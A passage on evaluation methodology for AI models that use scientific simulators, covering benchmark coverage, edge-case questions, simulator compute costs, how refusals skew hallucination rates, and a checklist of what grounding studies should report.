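A test that includes only questions the simulator can answer, such as PHREEQC-MCQ-200, measures how much the simulator helps when it applies, but overstates the benefit for users who also ask other questions. If a simulator adds 40 points on the questions it can answer and doesn't affect the rest, and those questions make up 40% of what users ask, the overall gain is 16 points. Researchers could estimate that share by sampling real requests, which Cappello and colleagues propose to collect in "field-style experiments".

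The test also needs questions that the assistant should not answer as asked, such as requests with a missing value. Shamseldein's benchmark includes four edge cases, such as a bus that doesn't exist or a load of zero, and DeepSeek-V3 handled two correctly. The Wilson interval for two out of four is 15% to 85%, so a useful test needs many more such cases.

### Counting the cost of simulator runs

An assistant that can run a simulator as often as it likes may find the right answer by trial and error. That is reasonable if a run takes a second, but not if it takes a day on a large computer. Cao and colleagues counted the calculations required for each run of 11 simulators. The models' first choice of setting succeeded in 45–62% of tasks. With up to ten attempts, the models succeeded in 66–81%, but they were 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a simple program that scanned through possible values.

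A fair test should therefore limit the computing time available for simulations and report how much the assistant used. Computing time also limits the size of the test. With 340 questions, four runs of each and two conditions that use the simulator, the test would require 2,720 simulator sessions. At one hour each, they would take almost four months of continuous computing on one machine.

### What to report

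Refusals lower a hallucination rate measured per answer, and one model can refuse far more often than another. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often coding models name software packages that don't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or returned no usable code in 1.3% of its answers, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 31.5%.

A study of grounding should report at least the following for every condition:

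- the definition of hallucination, including how it treats true claims that the source doesn't support
- the unit counted (claims, answers or tool calls) and the average number of claims per answer
- the judge, what it could see, and its sensitivity and specificity
- abstentions and runs that ended without an answer, each counted separately from clean answers
- completeness, scored on the same answers
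- the share of claims that the simulator can check
- intervals that allow for grouped questions and repeated runs
- model versions, settings, step limits and the dates of the runs
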